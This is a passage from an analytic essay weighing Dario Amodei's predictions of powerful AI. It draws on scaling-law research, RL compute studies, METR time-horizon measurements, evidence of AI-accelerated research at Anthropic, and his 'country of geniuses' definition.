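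Researchers disagree about whether abilities arrive gradually or suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported tasks on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones abruptly did well. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring, which can make steady improvement look sudden. For example, if a calculation has 20 steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes correctly in 12% of cases. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 82%.

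The same effect appears outside language. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained small programs at Google DeepMind to play two video games. The average game score was too uneven to extrapolate, so the team compared pairs of programs on identical game levels and converted the results into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the ratings by about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, and this straight-line trend predicted results at up to a hundred times the compute used to fit it.

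Schaeffer's reply explains the curves convincingly, but it doesn't help an employer much. If a job requires getting all 20 steps right, a model becomes useful quite suddenly, even though a researcher who measured single steps could have predicted it. The loss formula can't be used to predict which ability will arrive next, because it contains no tasks. The evidence therefore supports Amodei's claim that models improve predictably in general, but supports him less if he means that anyone can use the curve to predict when a particular ability will arrive.

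Loss does partly predict ability, though. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. How well a model predicted human moves before RL was a good guide to how many puzzles it would solve after a given amount of RL. Chess is a narrow subject with exact answers, but a smaller test with a language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

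### "Pretty close to pure scaling"

Amodei told Kamath that developers had made "a few modifications like RL, but not really very much", and that the recipe was still "pretty close to pure scaling". He explained this view more fully to Patel. He had first written it down in 2017 in "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which argues that clever new techniques matter little and only seven things matter much: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal that can keep driving improvement as training grows, and two factors that help keep the calculations numerically stable. Predicting the next token is one such goal, and succeeding at tasks, as in RL, is another. Amodei said he had seen little since 2017 that did not fit the hypothesis.

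RL was a small modification at first, measured by compute, but its share has since grown. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for its model R1-Zero, which was 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training.) OpenAI's RL compute then grew more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. By July 2025, a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training, according to Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* Amodei's remark to Kamath is easier to defend if he meant that RL is the same idea applied to a second kind of training, which is what he told Patel.

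The word "pure" is harder to defend. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues used higher-precision arithmetic in a model's final layer. This raised, from 52% to 61%, the success rate they expected the model to approach with unlimited training, a larger gain than many developers would get from much more compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that nine months of work on pre-training methods let the company match its previous model with less than a tenth of the compute.

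The big-blob hypothesis is consistent with both results, since its list of factors includes numerical stability and data quality. But a list that broad leaves plenty of room for the cleverness that is supposed to be unimportant, and it is hard to think of an improvement in training that would count against the hypothesis. It works better as advice to prefer methods that keep improving with more compute than as a claim that compute accounts for nearly all progress.

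### Straight lines and S-curves in reinforcement learning

Amodei also told Patel that results from RL are "log-linear" in the length of training, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points to the score. He said other companies had published this for mathematics contests and that Anthropic saw it across a wide variety of tasks. The charts in Meta's Muse Spark announcement support him, showing log-linear growth on the training problems and smooth gains on problems not used in training.

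A straight line of this kind cannot continue forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (K − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

R is the share of problems the model solves after using compute C, R0 is the share at the start, K is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s is the steepness. Suppose a model starts at 30%, with a ceiling of 61% and a steepness of 1. At M it solves about 46% of the problems. With ten times as much compute it solves 58%, and with a hundred times as much, just under 61%. The second tenfold increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the first and adds about a fifth as many percentage points.

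The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all. In the largest, a curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half. Different training methods had different ceilings, and some that looked better early on did worse with more compute, so simply extending the early results would have led to the wrong choice of method.

The S-curve and the straight line are hard to tell apart because the middle of an S looks straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs on a model with 14 billion parameters, and both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The run that used only mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming problems leveled off where the straight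 line predicted further gains. Predictions held up well on mathematics and less well on coding and planning.

Other studies from 2026 are consistent with this. Shen and colleagues found log-linear gains from RL in chess, but they stopped most runs before any plateau could appear. *Predictable GRPO (2026)* uses the mathematics of a common RL method to derive a curve with a plateau, and matches it to the training of three models. Zheng and colleagues found that the best network size in one of their games did not rise steadily with compute, and they argue that researchers should not expect a scaling law for every RL environment.

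A plateau applies to one model trained in one way on one set of problems, so a developer can often get past it. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, larger models had higher plateaus. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training (2024)*, a survey since updated to cover those experiments, adds that the larger of their two models overtook the smaller with a sixth of the RL compute. Shen and colleagues found something similar to Amodei's chemical reaction. Longer pre-training made later RL more effective, and the best share of the total budget to put into RL rose as that budget grew, from 5% to 32% for the smallest model in that comparison.

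None of these studies shows where the leading companies' own training runs fall on the curve. Patel pointed out to Amodei that there was no publicly known scaling law for RL like the one for pre-training, and Ord notes that OpenAI removed the compute figures from its best-known RL chart. Amodei's claim that his view rests on things anyone can see is therefore much truer of pre-training than of RL, which has become more important to his forecast.

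### Has scaling hit a wall?

People who say that scaling is "hitting a wall" may mean that the curves no longer hold and more compute has stopped lowering the loss, or that the curves still hold but the next step has become too expensive. Ord makes the second argument, which follows from the scaling laws themselves.

Ord's evidence on RL comes from OpenAI's charts of its models' scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Using a hundred times more compute for RL raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Giving the model a hundred times more compute to reason while it answered raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that RL would need 10,000 times the compute to produce the same gain, and o3's results were roughly in line with this.

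Ord then estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL. The first million-fold increase no more than doubled the cost of training, because RL began as a tiny part of the total, but another would multiply the whole cost by a million. He calculates that xAI would have to replace every chip in its largest data center with five data centers of the same size, and then use five years of the world's electricity. He concluded in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase in RL might bring another jump in reasoning, but that cheap gains from RL would end there.

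*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI's February reply, agrees that letting a model think for longer is often more efficient than giving it more RL. But it considers the 10,000-fold figure shaky, since Ord read it from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better methods can also make the curve steeper. The recipe by Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as fast as an older one on comparable tests, although with far less compute than OpenAI used.

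Epoch AI also argues that high costs do not last. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. The group estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, but cautions that cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

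This answers Ord's worry about the price of using an existing model better than his worry about the price of making the next one. The progress of 2026, including the 49 physics problems, does not settle the question, because Ord had allowed for one more jump. That progress could have come from more RL or from better RL, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without knowing how much compute the companies used.

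The disagreement over pre-training is more direct. Ord wrote in October 2025 that pre-training scaling had "stalled". Four months later Amodei told Patel that it was still giving Anthropic gains, and Meta's announcement in April described a scaling law that the company had fitted to small models and used to compare its methods. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight bend in their curve at larger scales, which means that progress takes more compute than a pure power law would suggest. But none of the measurements discussed here shows a point at which more pre-training stopped lowering the loss.

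### Data and power

The loss formula assumes that developers can always find more text. Using one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on 26.5 trillion tokens, using about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which is close to the scale of the largest training runs of 2025. A model ten times larger would need 292 trillion tokens, about 200 times as many as Chinchilla used. Another of their methods gives 1,425 trillion, so the requirement is uncertain by a factor of five.

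Some good sources of text had already run short by 2022, when Chinchilla went through Wikipedia more than three times during training. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their results held for different kinds of text as long as the model did not see the same material repeatedly, so a developer who reuses text cannot rely on the formula. The problem is worse for companies that want models to be cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that they often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because the extra training costs less than running a larger model for millions of users.

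RL eases the shortage of text, since a model's own attempts at a task become new training material. But it requires a supply of tasks and enough compute to attempt them many times. Ord estimates that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute from RL as from predicting text, because a long attempt may produce only a single mark of right or wrong.

Electricity supply limits how far a developer can move along the curve, but it doesn't change the curve's shape. Ord's example of five years of world electricity involves about a million-fold increase, which nobody is planning. A tenfold or hundredfold increase depends on how quickly companies can build power stations, chip factories and data centers, and Forethought lists power and chip manufacturing among the possible constraints. If growth in compute slowed from fourfold to twofold a year while methods kept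 improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of twelvefold. On a logarithmic scale, progress would slow by a little over a quarter. That could delay what Amodei forecasts by months or years, but it would not stop progress.

### A missing ingredient

The objections so far accept that scaling works and question how long it can go on. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scaling, objected instead that models still generalized far worse than people and that more scale alone would not fix this. He told Patel in November 2025 that the field had been in an age of scaling since 2020 and was now returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers.

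Sutskever may be right about this, and Amodei's forecast could still be close. Better methods already account for over 40% of the growth in effective compute, by the estimates Forethought cites, so research never really stopped. Ord points out that the human brain learns from far less text, which shows that a more efficient way of learning exists. If researchers found one, they could run it immediately in data centers built for today's methods, and progress might suddenly speed up. But nobody can predict such a discovery by extrapolating a trend, so a forecast that depends on one deserves less confidence than Amodei expresses.

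Patel put a related objection to Amodei. He attributed it to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, but warned that he might not be giving Sutton's exact view. Something that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and special practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. On this view, models' need for them suggests that they lack the basic human ability to learn, and that companies are scaling the wrong thing. Yet Amodei thinks Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues for general methods that exploit growing compute, makes basically the same point as his own hypothesis.

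Amodei agreed that there was "a genuine puzzle" in how much text models need to learn. They train on trillions of tokens, while a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 23,000 years to read a trillion words. He guessed that the difference probably did not matter. In his view, pre-training is somewhere between human evolution and human learning, so comparing it with one person's education is misleading. He also said that the practice environments were meant to produce general ability rather than teach every skill separately. He expected training on a wide enough range of tasks to do this, as training on a wide range of text had done for GPT-2.

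The evidence on that last point is mixed. Meta reports that gains from RL carried over to new problems, but it does not say how different the problems were. Cheng and colleagues trained one model from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tasks in other fields one improved while the other got worse. They also examined whether RL taught the Qwen model new ways to solve problems or only made it favor methods it already had. The model mostly settled on fewer methods, though 12.7% of its answers used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question.

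Amodei could fairly reply that these models were small and narrowly trained, much like GPT-1, which was trained on fiction, and that broader training would change the results. Developers have since trained far larger models on far more varied tasks, but they have not published experiments that compare narrow and broad RL at that scale.

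## From a rising curve to a date

A scaling law relates compute to loss. It includes no dates, and an employer can't tell from a lower loss what work a model can do. To predict "human-level AI within a few years", a forecaster also needs a measure of ability in human terms, the rate at which it grows, a level on it that counts as human, and some reason to think that the trend will hold until then. Amodei did not spell these out to Kamath. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the link between measurable quantities, such as loss and benchmark scores, and general intelligence as unclear. It also notes that a forecast deserves more confidence when several independent trends agree.

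### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI ability in human terms comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR rates a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, times them, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts the same task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

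METR next fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give its formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, a reflects the model's ability, and b is how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

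Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. It completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 99% only for tasks of little more than a minute.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The horizon is also an average, and results vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

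Between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, reaching about an hour in March 2025. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over the 20 months between the two estimates, which is slightly slower than the reported rate.

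### Nine or ten months to a working month

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. The time until models reach a horizon of that length is

months = doubling time × log2(threshold / present horizon)

The threshold is 6.2 times the present horizon, or about 2.6 doublings, so reaching it would take nine to ten months. On this projection, some public model will succeed at month-long software tasks half the time by about September 2027.

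Even a large error in the present horizon moves the date only moderately, because the date depends on the horizon's logarithm. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that differences between the people METR timed could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The choice of trend and threshold affects the date more.

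| Assumption | Months from November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months, threshold of 167 hours | 9.5 |
| The same, but the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 13.8 |
| The same as the first row, but doubling every seven months | 18.4 |
| The same as the first row, but a threshold of a working year (2,000 hours) | 22.4 |

Nobody has shown that a month is the right threshold. It is a round number that seems long enough to represent a job, and a forecaster who chooses a year instead will predict a date more than twelve months later.

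The starting point is also uncertain because METR has changed its tasks. By May 2026 the best models were solving so much of the old set that METR warned it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the one-hour figure. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. Over 2.6 doublings, though, that 20-day difference adds up to only about seven weeks.

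Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem in the old data. On tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI hardly rises with length, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the growth before 2025 was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. Above half an hour, the relationship is close to what METR assumed, so the problem has little effect on the trend since then.

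A 50% success rate is a low bar for an employer. METR reports that time horizons at 80% success follow a very similar trend, and it expects the same at higher success rates. A stricter standard should therefore delay the date without changing the slope. But METR does not report a horizon at 99%, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

The bias towards software is harder to correct. METR's tasks are self-contained, with complete instructions and results that a program can check. The people it times are new to the task and probably take longer than an employee who knows the project, so a horizon of 167 hours means about a month of work for a newcomer. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole of the work than when a program scored it.

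Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. A projection from an index of benchmark scores gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate and 177 times Google's, which are therefore about 12 minutes and 9 minutes at a success rate of 80%. If the horizon started at 12 minutes and doubled every 3.6 months, it would take almost three years to reach a working month. Naam adds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied, which would push the date back further.

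He also discusses some objections, including that many of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the jobs that employees give a model cannot be done as described, no model will reach an 80% success rate at any task length. His ratios are probably too large for that reason, but METR's own findings on messy work give reason to expect some gap.

The projection also assumes that growth stays exponential. In February, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposed an alternative to METR's exponential reading. METR responds to such proposals by saying that its data show no sign of a slowdown and that, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. Researchers met the same difficulty with reinforcement learning. The growth since February is evidence against an early plateau,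 but it cannot show that 2.6 more doublings are coming.

### Even odds

Amodei's forecast does not come from METR's formula. When Patel asked why he expected the country of geniuses in one year and not ten, Amodei separated a cautious claim from a bold one. He gave the cautious claim, that it would arrive within ten years, a 90% chance. In 2019, when he first saw scaling work, he had given the basic idea about even odds.

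He assigned half of the remaining 10% to events that nobody can rule out, such as turmoil at several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. The other half was for his one doubt about the technology, which concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He had no such doubt about programming, where he expected models to do the whole job within one or two years. Later in the interview he raised the ten-year figure to "99%, 95%".

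Amodei's bold claim was a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that the wait would be one to two years, or maybe one to three. Even with the three-year wait, he thought there was about a 50% chance that a country of geniuses would not exist by February 2029. Someone who expected it in 2030 would have disagreed with him only slightly. He saved his strong language for the ten-year claim, saying it was "crazy" to think that it would not happen by 2035. The tsunami image, which he used with Kamath the same month, fits the short wait he predicted better than the 50/50 odds he gave it.

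Patel thought the doubt about verification suggested that models did not really generalize, since people get good both at tasks they can check and at tasks they cannot. Amodei answered that he was almost sure because models already carried skills over from one kind of task to the other. At worst, he said, they would do everything verifiable and much of the rest.

METR's November update included tasks of the kind he was less sure about. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The physicists who gave 50 calculations to GPT-6 Astra got similar results when they asked agents for research ideas.

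These results show that models lag on such tasks, but the lag may only mean a later date. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score work too, and METR's earlier studies of other fields found similar exponential growth from different starting points. If the horizon for work that needs judgment were sixteen times shorter but grew at the same rate, it would be four doublings behind, or a little over 14 months. Amodei's doubt becomes serious only if growth on those tasks is slower, and researchers have measured that growth rate far less well.

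### AI that helps to build AI

The curve could also get steeper. If models speed up AI research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research more, a process called recursive self-improvement. In February, Amodei told Patel that coding models were making Anthropic perhaps 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months before. He expected the effect to snowball rather than arrive all at once.

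His reason was Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up only part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster, and k is how many times faster it gets. If coding were half of AI research (f = 0.5) and AI made it ten times faster (k = 10), research as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would only double in speed. To speed it up further, AI would have to take over other parts of the work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

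Patel doubted that the gains were real. He cited a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. He also asked why the company with the best coding model had not pulled further ahead of the others. Amodei replied that a 5% advantage had been too small to notice, that rivals also used Anthropic's models, and that a company under such commercial pressure would soon find out if its tools were slowing it down.

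Anthropic published its own figures in June. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In February 2025 the share was in the low single digits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Neither number measures progress in AI. Patel had pointed out in February 2026 that compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the code in one sense, and Amodei had agreed that the share of lines was a very weak measure.

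By September Amodei was claiming much more. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He gave this acceleration as one of two reasons for slowing down.

Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, that growth in compute did not explain the change, and that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.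 The evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers.

Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump in the spring and otherwise steady progress. The sustained acceleration was visible only when Anthropic's unreleased models were included. Amodei had told Kamath that his view followed from things anyone can see, but by November the best argument for a short timeline relied on evidence that outsiders could not see.

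METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial that provides more direct evidence. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models and gave everyone eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. Random assignment avoids the weakness of surveys, in which people can be wrong about how productive they are. But the trial used a single task with a measurable result, whereas the tests of AI that METR's staff rejected came from models doing research with no such result. METR (2026) also examined another Claude model, Mythos 5.2, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

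Forecasters took the report on Anthropic very seriously. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reads METR's result as AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the project's previous forecast, published less than three months before, even the most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

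METR measured the doubling time of 3.6 months while AI was already helping with research, so halving the projection's nine or ten months would count some of that acceleration twice. The date gets earlier only if AI's contribution keeps growing. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the material that Anthropic removed.

### Three forecasts and what became of them

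Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. Three of his forecasts are specific enough to check.

The first was his August 2023 forecast about an hour's conversation, which he expected to come true within two or three years. By Patel's own account, it did. The best-known experimental evidence falls short of the forecast, because the judges who took GPT-4.5 for a human talked to it for only five minutes. Even so, few people who use the models of 2026 would dispute that the forecast came true.

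His second forecast, made at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, was that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He later told Patel that the 90% had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, though the original forecast had no such restriction. His claim about Anthropic also seems inconsistent with the company's own figure for May 2026, eight months after the deadline, which was "more than 80%". The two figures may measure different things, because code that a model writes does not always end up in the final product. But the twelve months for "essentially all" ended in March 2026, and Anthropic had not reached that level two months later. AI's share of code rose, as he predicted, but more slowly than he forecast, even at the company where adoption was probably fastest.

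Amodei also complained that people had misunderstood him as predicting that 90% of programmers would be unnecessary. The complaint is fair, because he put several stages between AI writing 90% of code and that outcome. In one of them, models do 90% of an engineer's whole job, including testing, setup and writing memos.

The third forecast matters most, and its wording has changed several times. In October 2024, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In 2025, Anthropic dropped most of the caution and told the US government to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027. By February 2026, Amodei recalled the essay as saying "2026, maybe 2027", which is firmer than what he wrote, though he called the forecast a hunch that could be off by a year or two. In June he wrote that it would probably take another year or two of scaling,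 which means mid-2027 to mid-2028.

It is now late 2026, and models have proved theorems that generations of mathematicians could not. But powerful AI, as Amodei defined it, would also do the long independent projects of a very capable employee, and none of the six models that Epoch tested in November met its standard for staff. Powerful AI could still arrive in early 2027. If the June estimate is right, the company's 2025 forecast will have been about a year too early, a small error compared with the decade that Patel suggested as the alternative.

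Amodei's most accurate forecast was about conversation, which a model can do well without being reliable. Writing most of a company's code takes more reliability, and working alone for weeks takes still more. His dates slipped for both of these harder tasks.

### Is the prediction free?

Suppose two people had tried Amodei's method in March 2025, starting from METR's figure of one hour. One extends the trend of the previous six years, a doubling every seven months, and expects a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026. The other thinks growth has recently sped up, assumes a doubling every four months, and expects 32 hours. The measured figure was 27 hours. Both extrapolated a simple curve, but the first forecast was too low by a factor of almost four. The second was closer because that person trusted the recent data over the longer trend, a choice they could not have made from the curve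 alone.

Extrapolation has failed in both directions, and Amodei did not count the failures. The AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI would speed up research in 2026 was far too low, and Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. By contrast, Naam calculates that the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than a hundred times those OpenAI and Google report for real work. The forecasts that were too low were mostly about progress on well-defined tasks, while those that were too high were about how useful that progress would be in practice.

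Extrapolation therefore works for predicting a few more doublings of something researchers already measure, and Amodei deserves credit for using it when many experts did not. It gives much weaker support to a date for human-level AI, because the forecaster has to choose the trend and the threshold, and assume that success on tidy tasks carries over to untidy ones.

Even people who work with the data every day find these choices hard. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from five for its predecessor two and a half months earlier. In March, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative, but warned that the true figure for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5.3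 to 66 hours. If she had extrapolated from that jump to November, she would have expected more than 250 hours. METR later reported 27 hours, which is close to her January forecast, although its new tasks make the comparison rough.

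## The "country of geniuses in a data center"

Amodei's dates are for the arrival of powerful AI, which would be far more than a machine that matches a person. His argument that it will transform society depends on both what it could do and how quickly companies, laboratories and governments could put it to use.

### The six properties

Amodei defined powerful AI in his 2024 essay and repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. As Amodei describes it there, it has six properties:

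1. Intelligence: it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.

2. Interfaces: it has everything that a person working remotely has, including video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and uses all of it more skilfully than the most capable humans.

3. Independence: it takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and does them as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary.

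4. Physical control: it has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

5. Numbers and speed: the computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

6. Cooperation: the copies can work on unrelated tasks or together, as colleagues do.

A machine that did one skilled employee's job at an employee's pace would count as human-level on most definitions, but it would fall far short of this list. Much of the difference is in the number of copies and their speed. One million copies at ten times human speed, which is below the bottom of Amodei's range, would do ten million person-years of work in a year. UNESCO counted just under nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. A person also works only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so copies that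 ran day and night would do about 44 million person-years. These figures measure effort rather than results, since a million copies of one model would share its blind spots and might often repeat one another's work.

Amodei has also used the phrase for something much weaker. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, Business Today (2026) reported, he described the country of geniuses as AI agents "more capable than most humans at most things" that could coordinate at superhuman speed. That standard requires a model to beat the typical person, whereas his January essay requires it to beat Nobel Prize winners. He told the summit that models were still a few years from surpassing most humans at most tasks, according to Outlook Business' *India Has Central Role to Play Amid Challenges Around AI's Potential Misuse*, but the essay says the stronger version could be only one or two years away.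 He therefore gave the weaker version a longer timeline, though he may have been speaking loosely to a general audience.

In his conversation with Kamath, Amodei excluded physical work from what the country of geniuses does and called robotics "a distinct thing from what's happening now" (People by WTF transcript, 2026). He thought it possible, "maybe even likely", that AI would eventually surpass most people at physical work too.

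### What existed by December 2026

Models have met part of Amodei's standard for intelligence, which is being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. They have proved theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove, which is one of his examples. But scientists usually win Nobel Prizes for work in which they also had to find the question, and physicists who tested the best models in October found them poor at that. Another of his examples is writing extremely good novels, for which there is no agreed test. Models are therefore ahead of laureates at solving well-defined problems in some fields, which falls short of the standard.

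AI models can already use a mouse, a browser and a camera feed, but not reliably. GPT-6 Astra failed more than a quarter of the tasks in a test of computer use, and leading models still misread pictures that people find easy to interpret.

Amodei's definition includes working independently on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would. The best public models can do software tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. That covers the hours and some of the days but falls short of a 40-hour working week, and a smart employee succeeds more than half the time.

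A model that writes code meets the requirement for physical control in a minimal sense, because it can send commands to any instrument with a software interface. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a more ambitious "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. There is little public evidence of a model running a laboratory in that way.

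A model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about 4,500 words a minute, over a hundred times as fast as a typist, but METR found that models usually finish whole tasks only several times faster than a person. Companies with hundreds of millions of users must already run a great many copies at once, though they don't publish how many. In his essay, Amodei expects data centers large enough to run millions of copies by about 2027.

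Copies of a model can already cooperate to some extent. They work independently by default, and developers run teams of agents on one problem. Nobody has shown that a million copies could divide up a project as a large organisation does.

The definition requires all six properties together, so no publicly known system met it. The lack of reliability also reduces the value of the properties that models already have. If a person had to spend one hour checking every 20 hours' worth of AI work, checking ten million person-years of output would take 500,000 people working full time for a year.

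### "We would know it"

Amodei gave Patel a simpler test, that nobody in Washington could miss a country of geniuses, and it leads to the same answer for December. Mathematicians have noticed this year's proofs, but millions of tireless experts would also produce far more new drugs, devices and widely used software than have appeared.

People in Washington would probably hear of a country of geniuses eventually, but perhaps not at once, so the test works better for one that has been running for some time than for a new one. Amodei also told Patel that trillions of dollars in revenue might take one or two years to follow the technology, or even five, though he was skeptical of the longest wait. Meanwhile, the economy could look fairly ordinary. A company might also keep a powerful model to itself. Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022 because it feared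 starting an arms race, and METR's strongest evidence of faster research at Anthropic this year came partly from models the public could not use.

### What a genius would still have to wait for

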